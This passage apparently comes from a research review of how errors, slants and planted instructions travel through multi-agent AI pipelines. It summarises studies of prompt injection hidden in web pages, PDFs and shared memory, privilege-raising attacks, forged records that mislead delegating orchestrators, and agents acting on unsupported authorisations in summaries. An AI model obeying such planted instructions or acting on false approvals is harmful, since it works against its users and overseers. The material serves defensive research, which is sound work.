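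The extra objections did not change the outcome either, as 4 of the 60 runs released the harmful code in each version. The experiment also cannot show whether the sentence made the scanner better at telling harmful code from harmless code, because all the requests were malicious. A scanner that also blocked more harmless code would have produced the same figures.

Only comparisons across a row of the table change the wording while keeping the model the same. Comparisons between rows can't establish that scanners are more vigilant than reviewers, or reviewers more vigilant than approvers, because each role ran on a different model. The later checkers may also have received different code, since the developer agent sometimes removed the harmful part after an objection.

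In another test, Sidot asked the scanner to explain its assessment. The blocking rate rose from 20% to 44% in the version where the scanner was told it was the only control, and stayed about the same in the other version. If this effect is real, it is larger than the effect of telling the scanner that it was alone. One possible reason is that a model's earlier words influence its later ones, so a scanner that first describes what the code does may be less likely to approve it.

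The starting figure of 20% is puzzling, however, because the scanner blocked 41% of requests in the larger sample of the same version. Sidot does not explain the difference, which might come from a different form of the request. A rise from 41% to 44% would be negligible. The possible effect of explanations still matters for research, because asking checkers to justify their decisions may make them more careful. Sidot therefore scored the main experiment on the agents' actions, without asking them for reasons.

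False claims of prior approval also weakened the checks in this pipeline. Sidot works for Senthex, a security company whose monitoring software recorded the runs, and the paper argues for controls that track where a request came from. The data and analysis scripts are public, so others can check the counts.

### Giving the same model different personas

*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) came closer to swapping roles on a fixed model, though its roles were characters rather than jobs in a pipeline. The researchers gave GPT-4o one of 21 personas, such as a young parent, a religious leader, an investigative journalist or a medical expert. In each chain, 30 agents with the same persona rewrote a short news article one after another. They did this with ten articles for every persona.

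After each rewrite, an auditing model counted how many of ten factual questions about the original article could still be answered correctly from the new text. A chain's score is the average number of lost answers over its 30 rewrites. The young parent had the worst average, 5.48. Religious leaders, politically biased characters and lifestyle influencers also lost many facts, while medical and technology experts, investigative journalists and a politically neutral news agency scored below 2.

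These gaps come from fairly small differences at each step that compound over 30 rewrites. If a persona loses the same share of the remaining facts at every rewrite, an average of 5.48 corresponds to a loss of about 6% per rewrite, and an average of 2 corresponds to about 1.5%. In a pipeline with three relaying agents, the first persona would lose around 16% of the facts and the second around 4%. In practice, the share lost may vary between rewrites.

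The score does not distinguish a false statement from a missing one. Maurya and colleagues call an average score of up to 1 a factual error, between 1 and 3 a lie, and above 3 propaganda. By this standard, 66 of the 210 chains produced propaganda. But a rewrite that says nothing false can score above 3 by leaving out four of the ten facts, and a young parent writing about a crime might well skip the police procedure to talk about children's safety. The sensationalist news agency scored only between 2 and 3, which also suggests that the score captures a change of focus more than deliberate distortion. Leaving out facts is still a fault in a summariser, but a checker would have to look for it differently than for false statements.

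Maurya and colleagues think each rewrite adds a little more of the persona's priorities, especially when the topic matters to that persona. Religious leader personas, for instance, changed political stories heavily. One exception is the left-wing persona, which changed a technology story most. The article itself also made a large difference. The crime story lost an average of 4.2 answers across all personas, while one of the education stories lost fewer than one.

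Only the first agent in each chain received the same text as the first agents with other personas. Each later agent worked from text already written by agents with its own persona. A journalist near the end of the journalists' chain may therefore look careful partly because it received better text. When the researchers mixed personas at random within a chain, early distortions grew quickly. A careful agent late in such a chain can preserve what it receives, but it cannot restore a fact dropped earlier unless it can look the fact up.

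The experiment shows that the wording of a role can change how faithfully one model relays text. It is much weaker evidence that calling an agent an expert makes it a good checker, because the expert personas kept more of a story that was already accurate, and a rewriter that preserves everything would also preserve a planted falsehood.

### Changing what an agent aims for

Some instructions affect how readily an agent gives up its own view when another agent disagrees. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, using 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each debate, two of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and could revise their verdicts, for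 up to four rounds.

The standard prompt instructed the models to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to change their minds just to reach agreement. Under these instructions, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict far less often than its opponents did. In its debates with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of cases and Claude in 28%. In its debates with Gemini, the figures were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41% for Gemini.

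Sachdeva and van Nuenen then varied the part of the prompt that stated the goals. Removing it had no effect on how often the models revised their verdicts. A "balanced" version, which gave agreement the same weight as correctness, made all three models revise more often, and GPT-4.1 changed the most. An "adversarial" version, which told each model to concentrate on convincing its opponent, made them revise less. The share of debates that ended without agreement changed as follows:

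| Pair | Standard prompt | Balanced prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

These figures show that agreement increased under the balanced prompt in both pairs that included GPT-4.1, although the paper's text says that agreement did not increase. In the third pair, the models revised their verdicts more often without agreeing more often.

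The prompts changed how flexible the models were, but not which was the most flexible. GPT-4.1 remained much less flexible than the other two under the balanced prompt. A developer who wants a less flexible checker may therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by rewriting its instructions, at least for models like these, which are now old.

These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether a revision corrected a mistake or introduced one, or whether flexibility reflected good judgment. In a pipeline, an instruction to seek agreement could make an agent more likely to accept both justified objections and false claims.

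A final variation asked the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. The share of their messages that appealed to this value rose from 24–31% to 38–49%, but the course of the debates hardly changed. An instruction can therefore clearly change how an agent explains itself while barely affecting what it decides. A reviewer whose prompt asks for rigour might write more rigorous-sounding comments and still approve the same drafts.

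The order in which the models answered also had a strong effect. When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas. They agreed on nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, but on only about 40% when Claude answered second. So GPT-4.1, which almost never revised a verdict it had already given, readily adopted Claude's when it read that first.

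## What collectors, summarisers and writers pass on

An agent can change a text substantially without being asked to judge it. To shorten a page, it has to choose what to keep, and when it rewords a sentence, it may change how certain the sentence sounds or separate it from its source. These changes remove some faults by accident and leave others in place, so the same summariser could relay one kind of fault rarely and another often.

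### What repeated summarising removes

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a telephone game with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains for each text. They tracked 26 details in one of the texts, an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries.

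On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived and the story shrank to about 50 words, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and other quantities usually did. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared. About half the hedges were gone after a single step, so the result matters for a pipeline of three agents as well as one of 100.

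Nothing in the story was false, so the experiment did not measure how well a relay removes errors. The results do suggest that a wrong renovation budget would probably survive, because the budget is central to the story, while a wrong percentage from the opinion poll would probably be dropped along with the correct ones.

In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0–10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. Repeated relaying toned down the overclaims but made the tentative versions sound more confident. Assertiveness was not measured again until step ten, so one summariser may have a much smaller effect on tone. Short chains can still lose a caveat, though. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, the study of verification-status laundering, a summariser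 and a memory compressor often shortened a note marked as unverified to a bare assertion.

Whether a point survives also depends on what surrounds it. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed arguments for and against two proposals, one of them to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. When four arguments shared a text, those classed in advance as strong kept 25% of their key ideas and those classed as weak kept 14%. The gap nearly disappeared when each argument was relayed alone. The environmental case for apartments, for example, kept 34% of its ideas alone and 14% alongside other arguments. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well, so the chains did not favour a side. But a summariser can still drop a valid minor objection because the page contains stronger points. A balanced text presenting three perspectives on data privacy lost even more.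 On average, fewer than one perspective remained recognisable at the end.

These rates depend on the instruction, which invited the model to leave things out. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains of repeated translation, a task that does not allow omissions. Distortion still grew with the length of the chain, but it was reduced by more restrictive prompts and a lower temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random.

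### What a summary can add

Summarisers also introduce faults. When an agent's context window fills up during a long task, the software prompts it to summarise its progress and discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) checked whether such summaries state permissions or restrictions that the record does not support. The tasks were simulated office and coding jobs, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared them with the record.

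On tasks held back for testing, the readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's. They confirmed a false authorisation in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In the recursion, these are introduction rates for two kinds of fault. The true rates could be higher, because the readers saw only what the program had flagged.

Most of the false authorisations had some basis in the record. In 18 of 42 cases, someone had given approval and then withdrawn it, and in 21, someone without authority had said that the action needed no approval. The summary included the approval but omitted the fact that cancelled it. For example, one summary stated that a colleague had approved a renaming, although he had withdrawn his consent two steps later.

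To see whether the sentences mattered, Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agent from the same point. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu pooled the first 120 runs only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the planned test, removing false restrictions made little difference. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restrictions and 119 without them.

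A vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," caused some of the false restrictions. Chu replaced it with one specifying where requirements come from. On held-back tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions then fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before, so the new wording did not simply make them less cautious.

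### Planted instructions at the summarising step

An instruction hidden in a web page usually has little to do with the rest of the page, so a summariser might leave it out as irrelevant even if it failed to recognise an attack. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, followed such instructions through a pipeline by putting a unique code in each one. Software searched for the code in everything that the agents read, saved or sent, and recorded how far it got:

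- *Exposed*: the code appears in material that an agent reads.
- *Persisted*: an agent writes it to shared memory.
- *Relayed*: a second agent reads it from that memory.
- *Executed*: the code appears in an outgoing message.

In the relay test, the first agent read a web page and saved a summary, and the second agent read the summary and sent a report. The hidden instruction asked for a report to an unauthorised address. All the models read the instruction in every run, but they differed sharply in what they saved:

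| Model in both positions | Runs in which the summary contained the code |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |

Whenever the summary contained the code, the second agent read it and carried out the instruction. The first agent had the same job in every row, and its relay rate ranged from 0% to 100%. A summarising role alone therefore does not determine whether a planted instruction gets through. The samples are small, so zero out of 40 for the two Claude models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and GPT-5-mini's true rate could be anywhere between 5% and 36%.

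The code is also only a stand-in for the instruction. A summariser that dropped the code but paraphrased the request would count as removing the instruction, and one that quoted the code in a warning would count as passing the instruction on. Wang describes the Claude summaries as accurate and free of the attack, but cannot tell whether this behaviour comes from the models' training, their system prompts or the design of the tools. The models may have recognised the instruction as hostile, or left it out because it was unrelated to the page's subject.

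### Why a zero at the end is ambiguous

A researcher who recorded only whether the second agent sent the unauthorised report would miss most of this. In a smaller test, Wang put the instruction in PDF documents and ran each combination three times. When the instruction was in visible text, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku ever carried it out. But while Claude's summaries never contained the code, GPT-4o-mini's always passed it to the second agent, which read it and did not act on it.

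The difference matters when someone changes the pipeline. With the clean summary, a developer could have replaced the second agent with a more obedient one without adding any risk from this attack. With the contaminated summary, the second agent was the only protection, and any other agent that later read the same memory would have been exposed. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports this danger in agents that keep files from one session to the next. Some models refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in the file, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it. Agents sometimes removed the instruction themselves, but at other times moved it to a more trusted location.

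A zero can also mean the attack was poor. Another of Wang's attacks, which asked the agent to raise its own permissions first, succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across all five models. GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed every instruction in the relay test, resisted this attack in all 28 runs. Wang attributes the result mostly to how obvious the attack was.

Wang also paired different models in the PDF test. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary for GPT-4o-mini, the code never reached the memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it for Claude Haiku, Claude carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Claude filters the summaries it writes but not those it receives from another model, though with only three runs Wang treats this as a hypothesis. A larger test in the same study gave a conflicting result. Wang placed the instruction directly in the memory, and Claude Haiku read it in 20 runs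 and never obeyed it. The two tests used different kinds of material, so the discrepancy could have several causes.

Mahoney, Erichson and Wei write in a project report that summarising agents often dilute or neutralise planted instructions before these can affect the final decision, but they give no rates. In their first follow-up experiments, instructions they had designed to last survived summarising and influenced later agents. An attacker who expects a summariser can therefore sometimes get past it, although another report from the project still treats reliable survival as something to test.

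### A slant in the plan

A slant is harder to remove from a text than a hidden command, because it affects which arguments the text contains. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested this with a chain of three agents, all running on Qwen3-8B. A planner produced an outline with a stance and three arguments, a drafter turned it into an opinion piece of about 250 words, and a reviser, told to add no new claims, polished the piece.

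In half of the 36 runs, the planner's system prompt also told it that it strongly held a certain value, which should shape its stance and arguments. The value was either detachment from worldly concerns or national security. The topics, such as remote work and what makes a career meaningful, do not naturally call for either. The drafter and the reviser kept their ordinary instructions and knew nothing of the change. GPT-5-mini then scored how strongly each text endorsed the value, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each figure below is an average of nine runs:

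| Value | Planner's prompt | Outline | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Ordinary | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| | With the value | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| | With the value | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The only measured loss was one point in one of the nine detachment runs. The outlines already had the top score, so the judge could not have recorded a strengthening and may have missed a slight weakening.

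Banning the reviser from adding new claims did not help, because the slant was already in the outline and could be preserved without them. If anything, the ban prevented the reviser from correcting the slant by adding a counterargument. The drafter could have removed the slant only by abandoning the plan it was given, and it had no other material to work from, much like an aggregator that repeats a corrupted worker's error. It is also unclear whether either agent should have objected, since an opinion piece is supposed to take a stance and a user could legitimately have asked for this one.

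Liu, Liu and Shen chose these two values because the model was especially susceptible to them in the study's main experiments. There, an agent read five other agents' answers to questions about a value and then answered the questions itself. The researchers measured susceptibility as the change in the agent's score for each one-point change in the average score it had read. For Qwen3-8B, this was 0.99 for detachment and 0.81 for national security, compared with an average of 0.56 over 56 values. In a network with several layers of agents, a value with a susceptibility of 0.28 soon faded. A value to which the model was less susceptible might therefore have faded in the writing chain as well.

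The role may still have made some difference. If the drafter and the reviser had each kept 81% of the national-security slant, about two-thirds of it would have remained at the end, but the judge detected no loss. An agent may reproduce a slant more faithfully when it writes from someone else's outline than when it gives its own opinion after hearing others. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and scales, and the ceiling on the scores could hide a loss.

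### When the next agent has its own evidence

An inherited slant can fade if the receiving agents have material of their own and a reason to consult it. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall 31 legislators and a mayor. In each chain, three agents judged in turn whether an official should lose office. Some chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various orders, and others used the same model for all three agents. Each agent had the same evidence, taken from Wikipedia and the official's Facebook page, and passed on a stance, a level of confidence and a short written reason.

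Hsu and colleagues showed the first agent ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall, and compared its stance with that of a matching agent that had not seen them. On a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for), the comments moved the first agent by +0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale it used. The later agents did not see the comments, and the shift fell to +0.105 at the second agent and +0.078 at the third, 54% smaller than at the first.

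The first handoff removed 39% of the shift and the second removed 26% of what was left, so a longer chain might not remove all of it. When the researchers showed the comments to every agent, the later agents' shift was larger by 0.032 on average. The effect of a mirrored set of comments, most of them against recall, faded much more slowly. It moved the first agent by only −0.066, and 71% of that shift remained at the third. The 54% reduction therefore applies only to the original set of comments.

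The prompt gave these agents the role of a political commentator who judges from the evidence, and it presented the previous agent's view only as a reference. Hsu and colleagues also recorded what each model concluded from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from its model's own conclusion. The agent kept the inherited stance in 58% of these cases and changed it in the rest, usually towards that conclusion. It kept the inherited stance more often when the sender used the same model (76%) than when the sender used a different one (53%). The drafter and reviser in *ValueFlow* had neither evidence nor an invitation to disagree, and either difference could explain why their slant persisted so much more.

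The influence on later agents also depended on what earlier agents forwarded. The later agents' average distance from their own evidence-only judgments fell from +0.097 to +0.021 when agents forwarded only the stance and the confidence, and to +0.067 when they forwarded only the written reason. Most of the influence therefore came from the written reason. Later agents may not have found the arguments convincing, however, because a written reason can also state a verdict or carry a tone.

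### Influence without the original claims

The comments affected the first agents even though these agents almost never repeated them. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found a specific claim from the comments in 4.9% of the first agents' reasons. Agents whose reasons contained no such claim still moved by +0.147. An auditor who searched the messages for the planted claims would have found nothing in most chains.

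Hsu and colleagues believe that the comments worked through tone, because the agents that read them wrote more negative reasons. Another possible explanation is that hostile comments led agents to select more of the official facts that count against the legislator. The judge would not have recorded these facts as borrowed claims, because it ignored any point that an agent could have taken from the official evidence. The next agent would then have received a one-sided reason made up of accurate facts.

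Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both this study and Wang's, with opposite results. It never saved the planted instruction in 20 relay runs, but the comments affected it more than the other two models, shifting it by +0.28, compared with +0.17 for GPT-4.1 and +0.07 for Gemini. The recall study covered only 32 cases on one political topic, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Even so, a developer who chose a summariser because it resisted planted instructions would still know little about how opinions in the source material affect it.

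### Relevance and truth

In most of these experiments, what an agent kept depended more on its job than on whether the content was true. Models asked for the important parts of a story kept the place and the money but dropped the hedges. The drafter kept the slant because the plan it was following was slanted. Such agents drop stray commands more easily than other faults, though some models copied them every time. They are likely to pass on false statements about the main subject and one-sided selections of facts.

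Only some of the losses help. A summariser tends to drop hedges, quotations and the names of sources early, and a later checker would need these to spot a weak claim.

None of these studies planted a known factual error among true statements and then tested the same model in both a relaying and a checking role, so it is still unclear how much of the filtering is due to the role. In Wang's test, changing only the model moved the relay rate from one end of the scale to the other.

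## When an agent relies on another agent's reading

A sub-agent normally returns only its final message, which Anthropic presents as a way to save space in the context window. The orchestrator therefore doesn't see anything in the sub-agent's files that would have made it suspicious. A model that rejects a false record when it reads the record itself might relay the same falsehood when it reads a sub-agent's report, even with the same role description.

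*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this by planting forged records in folders and changing which agent read them.

### A forgery that a careful reader can spot

The researchers wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed an invented treaty, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question offers two names, and both appear in the text, so an agent can't answer by picking the only name it finds. The folder always contains a genuine record with the right answer, other genuine files, and at least one forgery that supports the wrong answer.

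A careful reader can spot most of the forgeries by two signs. They have earlier dates than the record they claim to correct, and they lack the accession line, a registration entry that every genuine record has. The main versions were:

- *Correction notice*: says that someone has amended the original record.
- *Annotation*: a senior archivist's note saying that people have misread the record.
- *Repetition*: several later sources repeat the false answer.
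- *Stack*: all of the above, as five documents in a folder of 35 files.
- *Unmarked correction*: the correction notice without the two signs.

Another version contained an explicit instruction to the reader, and the models resisted it everywhere the researchers tried it.

Wang and Mannby count a "harmful revision" when an agent answers correctly without the forgery but gives the forged answer with it. They tested two programming tools. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers also wrote a small program that let them try more combinations of models.

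The orchestrator either read the folder itself or delegated the reading, to the weaker model or to another copy of its own model. In some tests the weaker model also read the folder and answered alone. The table gives harmful revisions out of 180, with a dash where the researchers did not run the test:

| Forgery | Product | Orchestrator reads | Weaker model reads and answers alone | Weaker sub-agent reports | Same-model sub-agent reports |
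|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Claude Code | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Stack | Claude Code | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Annotation | Codex | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Correction notice | Claude Code | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Correction notice | Codex | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Stack | Codex | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Repetition | Codex | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Unmarked correction | Claude Code | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Unmarked correction | Codex | 180 | – | 180 | – |

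In the first three rows, the orchestrator almost never accepted forgeries when it read the folder itself, but it accepted 11% to 42% of them when a weaker model read for it. The effect also appeared in small tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. Across these three settings, the orchestrator made no harmful revisions in 59 trials when it read the material itself, but made 32 in 60 trials when it delegated the reading. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

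### When a stronger reader helps

The paper's abstract reports almost no harmful revisions in over 1,000 trials in which strong models read for themselves. That count covers the first three rows of the table and the repetition test in the researchers' own program. The results in the other rows are quite different. Codex's orchestrator accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 direct trials, so delegation could hardly make the results worse. In Codex, repetition fooled neither the orchestrator nor the system with a weaker reader.

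Delegating to a weaker model therefore does the most harm when the stronger model would detect a forgery and the weaker one would not. Both orchestrators accepted nearly all the unmarked corrections, which is hard to call a mistake because archives do amend their records and nothing in the notice indicated that it was forged.

A model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so which agent in a system is weakest depends on what an attacker plants. In a simulation with 18 models, Wang and Mannby compared a forged document with an unsupported claim from another agent. The document changed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in all cases and Claude Opus 5's in 91%, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Unsupported claims never changed the answers of Sol or Opus 5, but changed Haiku's in 28% of cases.

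The title's claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent fits the annotation results fairly well, because delegation brought the error rate close to that of the weaker model alone. It fits the stack less well, because Haiku alone accepted that forgery in 136 trials, while the system with Haiku as the reader accepted it in only 75. The orchestrator may have rejected some of Haiku's conclusions, or Haiku may have read differently when asked for a report.

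With the stack, the system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that Haiku had got wrong alone, which is the number expected by chance, so it was not simply repeating Haiku's earlier mistakes either. Across the study's repeated measurements, two runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time, so a single run is weak evidence of which facts a weak reader will get wrong.

### Weak reading or delegation itself

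When an Opus 5 sub-agent read the folder for an Opus 5 orchestrator, there were no harmful revisions in 360 trials, so a sub-agent's report does not in itself make the orchestrator accept a forgery. Delegation also caused no harmful revisions when the folder contained no forgery, in 180 trials for each product, so the handoff did not distort these simple facts.

Tests of the repetition forgery in the researchers' own program support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4 harmful revisions in 180 trials when its sub-agent was another Opus 4.6. With three weaker sub-agents, the number rose to 98, 118 and 148. Changing the orchestrator made much less difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the sub-agent, Opus 4.6 made 98 harmful revisions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 97.

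The researchers changed the sub-agent's model and kept the orchestrator, facts and forgery the same, so these findings about the choice of reader are causal. Wang and Mannby also say that harm increased steadily as sub-agents got weaker. However, their table of pairs only classes sub-agents as "weak" or "same", so it is better evidence of a large gap between these groups than of a steady trend.

The wording of the request could also matter. An agent that reads the folder itself has to choose between two names, whereas an orchestrator writes its own request asking the sub-agent to summarise the folder's contents, which might lead to less careful reading. To test this, Wang and Mannby designed a "matched brief" control, which gives the sub-agent the original question word for word. The control would remove the harm if the wording caused it, but leave it unchanged if the weak reader did. They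 could run it only in their own program, because neither product let them rewrite the request, and the paper does not report the result.

In the other tests, same-model sub-agents also worked from requests written by the orchestrator and caused almost no harm, so such requests are not enough to cause harm on their own. They aren't necessary either, because the weaker models failed at least as often when they received the original question. The orchestrator's wording could still raise or lower a weak reader's error rate, but we would need the missing result to know by how much.

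These products also default to weaker readers less than Wang and Mannby suggest. They describe the cheaper sub-agent as each product's default. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Explore, Claude Code's built-in search agent, stopped running on Haiku in the middle of the year and now uses the main conversation's model, up to Opus. The user or the orchestrator now has to choose Haiku deliberately, though Anthropic still recommends sending work to cheaper models such as Haiku to control costs.

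### Delegation without an attacker

On the open web, delegation can cause errors even when both agents run on the same model and nobody has planted errors or malicious content. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models for facts such as the release years of books and the growth rates of countries. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, an orchestrator without web access delegated the searches to copies of its own model, which returned only their final answers.

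For facts older than the models' training data, both arrangements were right 77% of the time on average. For newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the delegating system 66%, even though the delegating system could make more searches in total. The difference varied a lot between models. Delegation lowered GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 89% to 35%, while the Qwen model did better with delegation in six of eight tests.

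Some of the errors came from the orchestrator's requests. When a user asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the novel. In requests about new books, GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work the title referred to. Only 6% of these guesses were correct when it was forced to delegate, compared with 63% when it wrote its own search queries. A single agent that guesses wrong also sees the search results that contradict its guess.

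This type of error hardly arises in Wang and Mannby's folders, where an orchestrator can ask a vague question and still get an answer about the right treaty. Their finding that delegation over a clean folder is harmless may therefore not hold for open-ended searches.

Sub-agents also left out information about failed searches. When a website refused access to a page, the single agent answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for the delegating system. Stojanovska and colleagues think the orchestrator recovered less often because it did not know which source had failed, although the affected questions may also have differed in difficulty between the two systems.

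They tried telling sub-agents to report pages they could not open. On prompts about recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 35% to 44% but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b from 73% to 64%. With only 30 prompts per test, either change could be due to chance. A complete record of the search would give the orchestrator more information, but it would also use up the context window space that delegation was meant to save.

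The orchestrators rarely acted as a second filter. On newer facts, they challenged 3.2% of the answers they received. They almost never challenged a correct one (0.2%), so their objections were mostly justified, but about a third of the system's final answers on these facts were wrong. They sent the same question out again more often than they challenged an answer, and they did so about as often when the first answer was correct as when it was wrong.

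### What the report leaves out

A strong orchestrator might accept a forgery from a weak sub-agent because the sub-agent's report leaves out the signs of forgery. Wang and Mannby could examine this in Claude Code because it makes the sub-agent's messages available. Opus 5 mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 trials when it read the stack itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

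| Report on the stack | Trials | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the missing provenance | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| Does not mention it | 84 | 54 (64%) |

The gap is large, but the researchers did not control what Haiku put in its reports. Haiku may have mentioned missing provenance mainly when it had already recognised the forgery and recommended the right answer. With the annotation, harmful revisions followed 7% of the reports that mentioned missing provenance and 13% of those that didn't, a much smaller gap that could be due to chance. Wang and Mannby therefore present the link as an association.

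Lost warnings also probably don't fully explain the stack's harmful revisions. If every report had mentioned the missing provenance and the 22% rate had stayed the same, the stack would still have made about 39 harmful revisions instead of 75. The same orchestrator made one when it read the record itself. A sentence about missing provenance evidently had less effect than the files, perhaps because Haiku could mention the problem and still endorse the forged answer.

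Another possible explanation is that the orchestrator has fewer chances to check when it delegates. With the stack, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 tool-using turns when it read the folder and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that searches for itself comes across the conflicting dates, while one that receives a finished report has no reason to look. They call this a hypothesis because delegation changes both the number of turns and what the orchestrator sees.

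In their Claude Code set-up, the researchers removed Opus 5's file tools to make sure it delegated. It therefore could not have opened the genuine record even if the report had prompted it to check, and could only ask a sub-agent again. This makes the test of evidence access cleaner, but the error rate could be lower in a system where the orchestrator can still open files. The researchers describe, but did not run, an experiment that would test the hypothesis by keeping delegation in place and either forcing or forbidding one check of the original record.

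### Giving the second agent the source

Wang and Mannby also directly varied access to the source, in simulations that put the text in the agents' prompts instead of in files. Thirteen models first answered a question correctly from a passage. They then received a message, presented as an expert's and containing a citation, in support of the wrong answer. The models had to decide with the passage still visible in some trials and without it in others.

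The models changed to the wrong answer in 1,161 of 2,340 trials (50%) without the passage and in 90 trials (4%) with it. GPT-3.5-turbo made all 90 of those changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 112 such changes without the passage and none with it. Part of the benefit is unrelated to resisting pressure, because the models also abandoned correct answers in 13% of trials when the passage was missing and nobody contradicted them.

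A longer chain shows how this affects an agent that combines reports. An attacker argued with a worker agent, the worker wrote up its conclusion, and an aggregator answered from that report without seeing the attacker's message or the source. The aggregators were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases (99%). Once the aggregators were also given the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were wrong as often as before. Adding the source was the only change, so its absence had caused the aggregators' errors.

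It is weaker evidence about the aggregators' judgment, because the facts were fictional and they had only one report, so they had no grounds for choosing the other name. An aggregator that receives reports from several workers could at least notice if they disagreed, unless the attacker had fooled all of them.

The source in this test was also easier to use than a folder that contains forgeries, because the aggregator received the record that settled the question. In the Codex trials with the correction notice, the orchestrator had access to the genuine record too, but it also found the forgery and accepted the forgery 172 times out of 180. How well a grounded check works therefore depends on which source the checker consults and whether it can recognise a false one.

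### The same words from a sub-agent or a peer

An orchestrator may also trust a report more because its own sub-agent delivered it. Wang and Mannby sent models a false report in two ways, with identical text. The models adopted the claim in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

The route therefore has a causal effect of its own. The peer test is small, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 61%, but even 61% is well below 85%. An earlier comparison, in which two Claude models rejected every peer message, had suggested a larger gap, but the researchers attribute about half of that gap to the report itself rather than the route. The result doesn't show which part of the route mattered. A sub-agent's result answers the orchestrator's request and arrives through the same channel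 as data from other tools, whereas a peer's message may look more like an opinion.

This effect could add to the harm from a weak reader, but it can't explain that harm on its own. In the folder experiments, reports from same-model sub-agents reached the orchestrator by the same route and rarely misled it. The route affects how readily an orchestrator accepts a claim, but not how often the claim is false, which depends on the reader.

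### Quoting the source or being suspicious

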